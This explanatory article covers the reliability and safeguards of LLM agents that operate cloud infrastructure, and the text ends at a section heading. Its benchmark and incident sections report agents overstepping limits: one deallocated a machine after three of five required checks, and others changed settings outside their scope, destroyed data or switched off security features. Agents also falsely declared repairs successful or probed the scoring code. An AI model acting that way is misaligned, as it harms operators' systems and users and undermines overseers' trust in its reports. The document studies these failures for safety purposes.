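# Reliability and safeguards for LLM agents that operate production cloud infrastructure

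## What do these agents do in a cloud system, and what can they break?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage, databases and networks over the internet, mainly from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Customers create, change and delete these resources by sending requests to the provider's control plane, the interfaces and services that manage them. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping services that run on this infrastructure available and restoring them when they fail. The engineers take turns on call, and much of their work after an alarm is reading telemetry, which consists of logs, metrics such as memory use and error rates, and traces that follow a single request through dozens of programs.

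Agents built on large language models now do part of that work. An agent here is a program in which a model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Some agents only read telemetry and suggest a cause. Others also perform write actions, meaning anything that changes the live system, which can fix an outage or cause one. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much thinner evidence for agents that change configurations or run unattended.

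### One incident, from alert to recovery

Microsoft illustrates its Azure SRE Agent with a web application named `app-service-prod` that has become slow. Such an incident starts with an alert, which a monitoring system raises when a metric, here perhaps the response time, crosses a limit that an engineer has set. The alert can start an agent directly. AWS sells a similar agent and lets customers start it from support tickets, PagerDuty (a service that pages engineers) and Grafana (a monitoring dashboard).

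Next comes diagnosis, during which the agent only reads data. The agent can use Azure's command line to find the application with `az webapp list` and fetch logs and performance metrics with `az monitor` commands. Memory use close to the limit could explain a slow application, but so could a faulty release or an overloaded database. The agent therefore also has to check what changed recently and choose a few queries that would distinguish between these explanations, as Bilal and colleagues describe for a service that slows down after a new release.

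In Microsoft's example, the agent concludes that memory is the problem and proposes restarting the application, warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The command, `az webapp restart`, is the only write action in the sequence. Restarting mitigates the problem by clearing the memory and restoring service, but whatever filled the memory is probably still in the code. Engineers accept this because speed matters more than a full explanation during an outage.

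Then the agent reads the memory metric again to see whether it has fallen. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google's internal agent, AI Operator, runs this check in a loop. The agent waits for a set period after each mitigation, and the loop ends if the alert has cleared. Otherwise, the agent opens a new investigation, and if it cannot find a cause, it hands the incident and its notes to a human engineer.

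In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, the engineer Takayama (2026) describes a complete run on AWS, using a ready-made demonstration in which a network fault cuts off an application's connection. AWS's agent investigated and wrote a mitigation plan containing the call `CreateRoute`, which adds an entry to the table that directs network traffic. Takayama pressed Approve, saw the new route in the web console and confirmed that the application had recovered. The run shows that the whole sequence can work, but it was an easy case with a single planted fault and doesn't show how often the sequence succeeds.

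### Four ways into the control plane

Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* that every way of accessing a public cloud uses the same layer of web requests. A "get" request reads something, "post" creates, "put" updates and "delete" destroys. Few people write these requests by hand. Instead, people and their agents use one of four interfaces built on top of them.

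Software libraries called software development kits let a program create and configure a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others) in a single call. An agent that uses them writes and runs code, usually in Python.

The command line does the same job with typed commands like the `az` ones above. It suits quick, one-off tasks, and it suits language models because the agent sends text and gets text back, including error messages.

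With infrastructure as code, an engineer or an agent edits a file that declares the desired state of the cloud, and a tool such as Terraform works out which requests will produce that state. Edits that look similar in the file can have very different effects. Changing an Azure machine from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper kind that the provider may take back at short notice, takes an edit to one attribute. Azure cannot make that change to an existing machine, so Terraform destroys the machine and creates another. If the edit attaches an extra disk instead, the machine keeps running throughout.

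The web console provides the same operations through pages and buttons. An agent reads screenshots and the structure of the page, then clicks. In a small trial by Yang and colleagues with GPT-4-generation models, creating machines took about thirty times as many steps through the console as through the command line, though the console worked well for looking things up.

Many companies add another layer, Kubernetes, which is open-source software for running programs across a group of machines. Engineers package a program into containers and declare how many copies they want, and Kubernetes starts the copies and replaces any that fail. The smallest unit it runs is called a pod. An agent usually works on Kubernetes through a command-line tool, `kubectl`. If the agent deletes one pod, Kubernetes starts a replacement, but if the agent deletes the deployment, which is the record that specifies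 those pods, Kubernetes removes them all and does not replace them.

### Reads, reversible writes and irreversible writes

A read such as `az vm list` returns a list of virtual machines without changing them. Reads rarely take a service down, but their output may contain a password or a customer's data. Microsoft found that its own agent had saved a customer's credential to memory.

A write is reversible if an opposite write can restore the old state. When DynamoDB, an AWS database service, rejects requests because a table has used up its write capacity, AWS has its agent recommend raising the capacity. If that diagnosis was wrong, an engineer can lower the capacity again, and the company has lost only a little money. A restart also brings the application back in the same configuration, but it can't undo the minute of downtime for users, so "reversible" describes only the state of the resource.

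Deleting a database table is irreversible if nobody has kept a copy, because a new table with the same name will be empty. The change from standard to spot can also be irreversible if the old machine's disk held data that exists nowhere else. To make that change safely without Terraform, an agent must first save an image of the old machine, and three of the four prototype agents that Yang and colleagues built failed at that step.

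The harm from a wrong action also depends on its blast radius, meaning how much of the system, its data and its users the action can affect. The command alone doesn't determine this. Google's engineers often "drain" a cell, which means telling the load balancer to stop sending traffic to one part of the system. At a quiet hour the rest of the system absorbs the load, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that the same drain may be high-risk during a regional peak. Microsoft also considers the target and the evidence. Shutting down a disposable test machine is routine, but shutting down a machine that other production services depend on may be catastrophic, even though the two commands differ only in the machine's name. A list of forbidden commands would therefore allow many dangerous actions and block many routine ones.

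Papapanagiotou and colleagues also expect an agent's mistakes to spread faster and further than a person's, because the agent acts faster and on more things at once. They give no figures to support this judgment, but the reasoning is convincing.

### How an agent differs from a script

Operators have used scripts to repair systems automatically, for example by restarting a crashed server, since long before language models existed. A script runs the steps its programmer wrote, in order. Microsoft advertises that its agent, by contrast, may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and added capacity in another, depending on what its investigation finds. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that no reviewer can read the program beforehand and list what it will do. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any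 two of them.

In a case from Microsoft, engineers had instructed an agent to deallocate virtual machines (stop them and release their hardware) after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. A script with the five checks coded as conditions would have stopped there. The agent instead matched the situation to an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it had every permission it needed.

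### Google's autonomy levels

Companies decide how much of this work an agent may do without people separately from how capable the agent is. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define Google's scale for this, which has five levels based on who performs each part of the response to an incident.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors | Investigate, approve, execute, handle multi-step problems |
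| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates | Approve, execute, handle multi-step problems |
| L2, partial | Monitors, investigates, executes | Approve, handle multi-step problems |
| L3, high | Monitors, investigates, approves, executes | Handle multi-step problems |
| L4, full | Everything, multi-step problems included | Nothing in the response itself |

At L0 only the alarm is automatic, though the paper elsewhere describes this level as entirely human-driven. At L1 the agent suggests a possible cause, and an engineer decides what to do and does it. At L2 the agent prepares an action and carries it out only after a person has approved the plan. Google treats L2 partly as a probation period, in which engineers learn whether to trust the safety checks, and partly as the level an action returns to when a check fails.

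An L3 agent detects, decides and acts by itself, but only in specific, well-defined scenarios. People often get a notification, and they still handle anything new. An L4 agent isn't limited to those scenarios. It works through a sequence of actions that no playbook covers, checks the effect of each, tries something else or rolls back when an action makes matters worse, and continues until the system is stable.

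The largest step is from L2 to L3, because from L3 on nobody sees an action before the agent takes it. Google lets an agent operate at L3 only in bounded scenarios, and only after sustained success on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right mitigation. Google reports that it currently runs AI Operator at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept each suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents. It says AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents in total.

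### What the products may do without approval

AI Operator is Google's own tool. Customers of the other two large clouds can turn on similar products today, and those two products differ considerably in what they are allowed to do without being asked.

AWS made its DevOps Agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, generally available in March 2026 (AWS, 2026). At first it could investigate and recommend but could not change anything in a customer's account. AWS added write actions on 25 August 2026 (AWS, *What's new*). Reads are on by default, but writes stay off until the customer gives the agent a role with the necessary permissions and then enables the feature. Even then, according to AWS, the agent must present the exact operation, its target and the steps to roll it back, and a person must approve before anything runs.

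The agent cannot perform some operations even with approval. According to AWS's guide to the feature, which Takayama quotes, the agent refuses to delete resources such as instances, storage buckets and tables, because operators should do this themselves with their own credentials. AWS also limits the agent to a list of supported actions, and the list is incomplete. In another of Takayama's tests, a missing firewall rule had cut off a database. The agent planned to restore the rule, but AWS blocked the call because it was not on the list.

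Azure SRE Agent has more freedom to act. Microsoft gives it two main run modes. In Review mode, the agent asks before it changes Azure infrastructure, and only an administrator can approve. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. The agent's general setting starts at Review, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own setting, which starts at Autonomous and overrides the general one. So a customer who accepts the defaults when writing a response plan gets an agent that may restart a production service without asking, if it has the necessary permissions. This default is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's advice on the same page, which is to use Review for production incidents and to watch the agent for two to four weeks before switching particular triggers to Autonomous.

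Even in Review mode, the agent can send an email, post to a Teams channel or query an outside data source without asking for approval, unless the customer adds further controls. Microsoft states that the agent can run any Azure CLI (`az`) command that a person can, including `az role assignment create`, which grants access to resources. Customers can also connect the agent to AWS and Google Cloud, though Google Cloud connections start with read-only access.

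Microsoft's engineers describe a stricter rule in their account of running the agent for a year. They say that in production it can currently read freely, must wait for a person's approval before every write, and cannot delete anything. This differs from the documented Autonomous mode, perhaps because the engineers are describing Microsoft's own deployment while the documentation covers what customers may choose. For customers, the setting on the response plan determines which rule applies.

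On Google's scale, AWS's agent is at L2 for every write, and Azure's is at L2 or L3 depending on that setting. Google requires an agent to qualify for L3 against a record of verified incidents, whereas an Azure customer can grant L3 by keeping the default setting.

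## How often do they succeed, and do they succeed every time?

Whether an agent should restart production services without asking depends mostly on how often it gets such decisions right. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. For operations work, they usually break part of a test system on purpose (fault injection), let the agent work on it and check the system's state afterward. Most published scores are averages over many attempts, so an engineer can't tell from them whether an agent that fixed a fault once would fix the same fault again. The engineer needs to know this before leaving the agent on call overnight.

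### A small trial in 2025

Yang and colleagues ran an early comparison in June 2025, with a separate prototype agent for each of the four interfaces. The agents had to create virtual machines (three tasks), change existing ones (three tasks) and look up facts about them (five tasks). The researchers ran each creation task eight times, with differently worded prompts.

| Agent's interface | Creating machines | Changing machines | Looking things up |
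|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Infrastructure as code | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web console | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Changes were harder than creation for the command-line and Terraform agents, because a change has to start from the machine's current state. The command-line and library agents had to fetch that state with extra commands, each of which was another chance to make a mistake. The Terraform agent kept a full copy of the state, but the copy was too long for its model to read at once. Changes that required rebuilding a machine failed most often. The Terraform agent did best on the switch from standard to spot, despite its low score for changes overall, because Terraform rebuilt the machine for it.

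The models behind these prototypes are long out of date. The table also can't show how consistent they were. Every success rate for creating and changing resources is a multiple of one third, and every rate for looking things up is a multiple of one fifth, so Yang and colleagues probably counted tasks solved, not individual trials.

### Live benchmarks and the restart loop

Two larger benchmarks appeared in 2025, AIOpsLab from Microsoft Research and ITBench from IBM. AIOpsLab deploys an application made of many small services, sends it simulated user traffic, injects a fault and gives the agent the resulting telemetry, according to *RIVA* (2026), a paper that used the benchmark to test a new agent. AIOpsLab scores four problems separately: detecting the incident, locating the faulty part, explaining the cause and repairing the fault. ITBench also covers security and other work, but 42 of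 its 94 scenarios are SRE incidents.

AIOpsLab and ITBench both have weak tests for a successful repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench accepts it if the alert has cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop that only restarts pods passes 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems, because the restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect. In both benchmarks, the agent can also remedy the fault by finding and switching off the pod that injects it, which is not possible in a real outage.

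*ITBench-AA* (2026), a successor to ITBench from Artificial Analysis and IBM, scores only diagnosis, not repair. When it was released in May, every model scored below 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 46% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5, but scored only 30%, partly because the scoring penalises an agent for blaming extra components. In Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, built on 884 incidents and 195 fault-free control cases in a system of 19 services, the best models found the root cause only 25% of the time. Traversal is a vendor in this market and benefits from low scores for general-purpose models, but its result is consistent with IBM's.

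### SREGym

Clark and colleagues built SREGym to fix the weaknesses they had found in the earlier live benchmarks. Each of its 90 problems breaks a running application on Kubernetes while simulated users keep sending requests. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces and run any `kubectl` command. It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis, repair the system and submit again when it believes it has finished.

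A language model judges the diagnosis by comparing it with the true cause and answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three ask whether the diagnosis names the right component, three whether it describes the fault correctly (the wrong port number, for example), and three whether it gets the extent of the damage right. A diagnosis needs at least seven "yes" answers to pass, so it fails if it misses one of these topics entirely. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also powered two of the tested agents. That isn't ideal, but its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

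A repair counts as successful only if ordinary program code confirms that the fault is gone, user requests succeed and the application's processes are healthy, so a cleared alert alone is not enough.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both general coding agents, and Stratus, a research agent built for SRE, with two different models. Each ran three times on every problem. In a second round, SREGym also injected noise, meaning small disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Two of these began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without noise and the second with noise.

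| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. It affected repair less, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time. Without noise, that combination had the best repair rate, which Clark and colleagues attribute to Stratus's ability to undo a failed attempt and try again.

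The kind of fault affected success rates more than noise did. Of SREGym's 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 resemble those, and 13 are new types, including failing disks and self-sustaining overloads. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of the old problems but only 17.9% of the new ones. Claude Code's success rate fell from 60.8% to 28.2%, and Codex's from 57.8% to 15.4%.

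In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors and the databases on that machine crashed. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic or poor error handling in the application. None suggested checking the disk, which is a standard step for a human engineer who sees input/output errors.

There were only 13 new problems, though, and three runs of each give 39 results per agent. Claude Code's combined rate on these problems was 28.2% (11 runs) without noise and 48.7% (19 runs) with it. Noise is unlikely to have made the problems easier, so the difference is probably due to chance, and small differences between agents in this group mean little. The drops from old problems to new ones are much larger and appear for all three of these agents.

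Clark and colleagues also read the records of the runs and found that all the agents tend to settle on the first plausible anomaly they find and stop looking for others, which the researchers call greedy diagnosis. In one problem, the website's front end lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus focused on a different service with a low memory limit, and Claude Code focused on the tracing software. Neither agent inspected the front end in any of its runs.

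Sometimes an agent had the right evidence but ignored it. In another problem, a changed password locked a service out of its database. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but blamed a memory shortage. It had seen that it could reach the database over the network but the login failed, which fits a password problem and not a memory problem.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

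The agents tested in SREGym repaired the system in 68% to 89% of the runs where they had diagnosed the fault correctly, depending on the agent and the noise. They also repaired it in 22% to 62% of the runs where their diagnosis was wrong. The difference between the last two columns of the table is the share of all runs in which an agent repaired the system after a wrong diagnosis. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 78.5% of runs, but it both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired the system in only 54.8%. Three in ten of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis.

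Some of the repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis reflect skill. An agent that sees the fault persist can drop its first theory and form another. The diagnosis score doesn't reflect this because it covers only the first submission. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. Human engineers also restore service before they understand the cause.

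In other runs, the agent applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and it happened to work. Restarts were the most common write action for both Claude Code and Codex. A success of this kind is weak evidence of reliability, because the next fault with the same symptom may need a different remedy. The agent may also have changed healthy components along the way, for example by raising a memory limit that was never the problem, and SREGym doesn't check for such side effects.

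An agent can restore a service without fully explaining why it failed, as the self-sustaining overloads show. In one of them, the researchers gave a hotel-booking application a very short timeout and up to 30 retries per request, sent it heavy traffic and then briefly reduced its processing power. Requests timed out, the retries added more traffic, and the overload continued after the processing power was restored. In problems of this type, a limit on processor or memory use also keeps the system close to collapse. Agents sometimes restored service by correcting the setting that triggered the collapse and restarting the application, but they almost never discovered the limit.

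### From an average to a streak

Claude Code's 75.6% repair rate is an average over three runs of each of 90 problems, so it doesn't show how often the agent would repair the same problem three times in a row.

If every problem is equally hard and the runs are independent, an agent with an average success rate of 75.6% will succeed three times in a row about 43% of the time (0.756³). If the agent instead always repairs certain problems and never repairs the others, its rate for three successes in a row is also 75.6%, and it stays the same for a hundred in a row.

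Real agents fall between these extremes. If the agent solves problem *i* with probability *pᵢ*, its rate for *k* successes in a row is the average of *pᵢᵏ* over all the problems. For example, an agent that solves half the problems every time and the other half 51.2% of the time also averages 75.6%. Its rate for three successes in a row is the average of 100% and 13.4%, or about 57%.

Whether an agent fails consistently or unpredictably matters more to an operator than its average success rate. If it always fails on the same kinds of incident, the operator can find them by testing and let the agent act alone on the rest. Google's rule of granting L3 only for specific scenarios relies on failures being predictable in this way. If the agent fails unpredictably on incidents it has solved before, no list of approved scenarios will make it safe to leave alone, and passing a test once is little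 evidence that it will pass again.

### Newer models on repeated runs

Fu and colleagues' Incident-Arena has the most useful measurements of repeated success, and it tests much newer models than SREGym did. It has only 20 tasks, but they run on realistic applications, including a copy of Slack with 35 pods of its own. It also judges repairs more strictly. After the agent finishes, the application must serve fresh traffic correctly for three minutes. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent must not have damaged protected data or changed anything outside the task's permitted scope.

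Each model in the table below attempted every task 15 times, three times at each of five reasoning settings. The last column repeats the calculation that gave 43% above, using each model's average.

| Model | Average success | Three in a row | Five in a row | Three in a row if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | 26.7% | 16% |
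| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | 13.8% | 5% |

Fu and colleagues calculated the streaks from each task's success rate instead of observing them, which probably overstates them by a few points at most. They also report several scores for the best single setting, between 60% and 65%, so these pooled figures are safer to use.

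GPT-6 Astra solved three of the 20 tasks on every attempt, never solved four, and solved the other 13 only some of the time. The different reasoning settings explain little of this variation. Among the eight models with five settings, average success rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

The table also shows that a better average doesn't guarantee better consistency. GPT-6 Sol has a slightly higher average than GPT-5.6 Sol but a lower rate of succeeding five times in a row, although both differences are small given that there were only 20 tasks. The best model overall also isn't the best at every task. GPT-6 Astra always solved one task that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved, but never solved another that Opus solved 87% of the time. A company choosing an agent would do better to test candidates repeatedly on the incidents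 it commonly faces than to rely on a leaderboard.

Many failures came late in the run. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failed runs, the agent declared success before the system had recovered, often while a backlog or duplicated records left by the fault still needed clearing. Nearly all the others failed a safety check. Some of those agents had fixed the fault and then kept making changes, such as raising a limit on database connections past its permitted maximum.

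In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a hung database node. Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code had the highest mean score, 89.2%. That score includes partial credit, and only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) were perfect. Those 28 were spread over ten tasks, so the agent must have been perfect all three times on eight or nine tasks. Six of its eight imperfect attempts were on the two tasks it never completed perfectly. DeepSeek V4 Flash was much less consistent. It completed eight tasks perfectly at least once, but by the same reasoning it completed at most four of them perfectly every time.

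InfraBench's tasks are easier than Incident-Arena's, or at least more forgiving, since the agents had full administrator access. Its separate checks catch failures that would be missed by testing only whether the system works again. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system functioned and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of those on cleaning up. The cleanup figure comes from two tasks, and in one of them almost every agent failed to remove a marker for an open incident.

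None of these three benchmarks compares agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live PostgreSQL databases and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. This comparison covers only database repair.

### Why the same agent gives different results

Language models normally choose each word partly at random from a set of likely candidates. An agent given identical information in two runs can therefore start with different commands, and the output of those commands affects what it does next. SREGym's agents typically ran 19 to 28 read commands before their first write. If an agent stops at the first plausible anomaly, reading in a different order can lead it to a different diagnosis and repair.

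Timing has a similar effect, because a live system changes while the agent reads it. Fu and colleagues came across this while checking their scoring. They altered one task so that a hidden process broke the database again about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 17 runs with the same settings, the agent reported that the fault was fixed in 11 and that it wasn't in six. Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent had tried a test write that happened to land in the brief interval when the database worked. On the unaltered task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

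Yang and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often when prompts included hints about the task and the interface, which real alerts seldom provide. Some variation in success has causes other than reasoning. In Incident-Arena, models sometimes refused a task because their safety filters misclassified it as a cyberattack, and a retry usually solved this. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 often failed to finish within the hour, which Fu and colleagues attribute to limited capacity at its provider.

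None of these studies separates the sources well enough to show how much each contributes. Making the model's choices less random would address only the first source, and the altered database task suggests that timing alone can make a correct report false. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) makes the timing harder still by running the system continuously and letting faults overlap.

### What Google reports from production

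Benchmarks use small systems. SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while large companies run thousands. Production results would be more convincing, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report some from Google.

Google compared incidents with and without a tool that suggests a likely cause to the engineer on call, and found that the suggestions cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. A second tool, which gathers the relevant evidence for an incident on one page, cut that time by roughly 44% for the incidents it supports, though Google doesn't say how it measured the 44%. This second tool relies on more than a hundred automatic checks written by product teams, who presumably wrote them for the problems they knew best, so the reduction may not extend to unfamiliar incidents.

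These gains are valuable, but they measure how much faster people work with help. An engineer can ignore a bad suggestion and lose a few minutes, while an agent acting alone would carry it out. AI Operator, which does take actions, has run on thousands of incidents, and Google compares its actions with those of human experts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one case where it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. They don't report how often this happens, or how often an action made an incident worse.

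The benchmarks give only limited evidence of harm. In 448 of Incident-Arena's 3,000 runs, the agent failed after changing a setting that the task did not permit it to change, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. Gao and colleagues had a language model review 16,511 commands from InfraBench, and it flagged 27. Most were attempts to look at the scoring code, but three destroyed data, including live copies held by a database, and two switched off a security feature across a cluster. Gao and colleagues warn against treating this as a rate of risky behaviour, because the review was incomplete. It may also have missed harm from commands that look harmless. In one task, opening a damaged database could discard the records needed to recover it, and 13 of the 18 combinations made that mistake at least once.

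*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that an agent should gain authority only when tests show both recovery and acceptable side effects at that level of authority. Testing for side effects requires a lot of data, because serious harm should be rare. If an agent does no harm in *n* independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. SREGym gives each agent 270 runs, so an agent that did no harm in any of them could still have a true rate of about one harmful run in 90. Showing a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 harmless runs on realistic incidents. Google may already have that many runs for AI Operator, but it has not published the results.

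## Why do changing, noisy systems make them fail?

Most benchmarks inject a single fault into a system that nobody else is working on. In production, traffic rises and falls, Kubernetes replaces pods, engineers release new code, and a second incident may begin before the first one ends. Even the small, unrelated disturbances in SREGym made every agent worse at diagnosis. An agent in production also acts on facts it collected minutes earlier, and some may no longer be true.

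### Evidence goes stale

A language model chooses each action based on its context, the text it is given to read, which includes instructions, earlier commands and their output. The program that runs the agent adds new text to the end of the context without changing the old text. If an agent reads that a service has three healthy pods and two of them then crash, the context still lists three. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model will treat the old value as true until the agent reads it again or another program reports the change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes software that records where each result came from and updates the result when its source changes.

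An agent may check something in one step and rely on it in a later one, after an attacker or an ordinary process has changed it. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use", a term that *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies to agents. The gap between check and use often lasts milliseconds in a script, but in an agent it includes the time the model takes to generate its output and any wait for a person to approve the action.

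Ordinary automation can fail in the same way, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* shows. Customers' programs use DynamoDB's address records to find the load balancers they should contact. One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October 2025, one copy made this check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The delayed copy then replaced the newer plan with its own, which the cleanup deleted because it was so old. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the affected region. Customers couldn't open new connections to it for almost three hours, and failures in services that depend on DynamoDB lasted into the next afternoon.

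An agent could avoid many such mistakes by checking the system's state again, but agents often don't. *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests tool-using agents outside the cloud, found that acting on outdated information was a dominant failure when conditions changed mid-task. The models kept to their old plan and repeated nearly the same calls without checking what had changed. The Azure agent that shut down a virtual machine after three of its five safety checks also lacked current evidence and relied on an earlier case instead.

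### Checking again before the write

Only some changes to a record make a planned action dangerous. Suppose an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and plans to promote it to production. Promoting it would do harm if the snapshot then fails validation, but is still safe if somebody only updates an audit field. Both changes raise the record's version number by one, so the agent can't tell from that number alone whether promoting the snapshot is still safe.

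In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 operations of this kind on a PostgreSQL database. Between the agent's read and its write, a second program made a harmful or harmless change. The researchers then compared several checks.

| Check before the write | Harmful changes followed by a harmful write | Harmless changes that blocked a safe write |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | None |
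| Read again, then write | All | None |
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | None | All |
| The record's version number is the same | None | 80% |
| The conditions for this action still hold | None | None |

Reading again failed every time because the researchers made the change between the second read and the write. When changes came at random moments, reading again led to harmful writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66% for writing without a check in one busy setting. The last three checks prevented all harmful writes in these tests because the database performs the check and the write as one step.

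The check on conditions covers only the conditions somebody has written down, even though it looks perfect in the table. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers they had left out of the written conditions, such as a new job starting to use a file the agent was about to delete. All five got past this check, but the version check stopped three.

The models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether a write was safe, and they put 87% of their proposals in the highest confidence band. A model's confidence can't account for a change that the model hasn't seen. Some models also miscopied the version number, and the wrong number sometimes matched the new version, which let a harmful write through. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that the software running the agent, rather than the model, keep the version number.

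After a write is blocked, an agent's next step depends on the error message. When the message mentioned only a version change and came with a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agents retried the harmful write in 48.2% of cases. When the message identified the failed condition and gave its current value, they retried it in 1.6%. These were small open models, and the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages don't predict how often such accidents happen in production. Still, the difference is large, and clearer error messages take little work to add.

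### Two agents can both be right and still cause a fault

Checking again isn't enough when two agents work on related tasks at once. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty release had put the wrong image (the packaged program that a container runs) on three services, including `geo`. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for `geo` (a trial copy that would later receive a small share of users' traffic) with the same image as `geo`.

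Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds, Agent B read `geo`'s image, which was still bad, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary with that image. At 8.2 seconds, Agent A repaired the three services on its list. Its final check showed the new canary, but Agent A treated the canary as outside its task. Both agents reported success, but the canary stayed on the bad image. It had no running pods yet, so no alarm would go off until the next release sent users to it.

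Agent B's information was correct when the agent used it, so a second read just before the write would have changed nothing. The order of the steps caused the fault. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up with the right image.

Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks that conflict in this way, half of them office tasks, and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. They chose the pairs to conflict, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents interfere with each other. The usual database remedies worked badly. Locks make one agent wait while another uses a resource, but the agents read so many resources that they often waited for each other and lost almost all the time saved by working in parallel. Discarding and restarting an agent's work after a conflict was slower than running the agents one after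 the other, and used 83% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The researchers' system instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides which steps to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence, and about 95% as reliable. In five of the 100 runs, the agent received the notice but wrongly decided the change didn't matter.

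Cloud providers reject some conflicting requests, but they do so late and with little explanation. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent Azure two requests at once, each adding a different subnet to the same virtual network. Azure accepted one and rejected the other because another operation was in progress. An agent that gets this error can't tell who is making the other change or why. Li and colleagues describe how one agent could try to delete a virtual machine permanently while another tries to delete and recreate it. Each gets unexplained errors and retries, so whether the machine still exists at the end depends on whose retry comes last.

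The prototype, CloudWeaver, sits between the agents and the cloud provider. It holds back conflicting requests and reports the blocking request to the agent. In the Azure trial, it completed all six operations in 25.6 seconds, compared with 33.0 seconds when they ran one at a time. Six operations are enough to demonstrate the idea, but too few to show that it would work for a large company.

A single agent can also conflict with itself. If a request succeeds but the reply is lost, the agent may send the request again and create a second machine. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) recommends attaching the same identifier to every retry, a standard protection that lets the receiver recognise the duplicate.

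### The files no longer match the cloud

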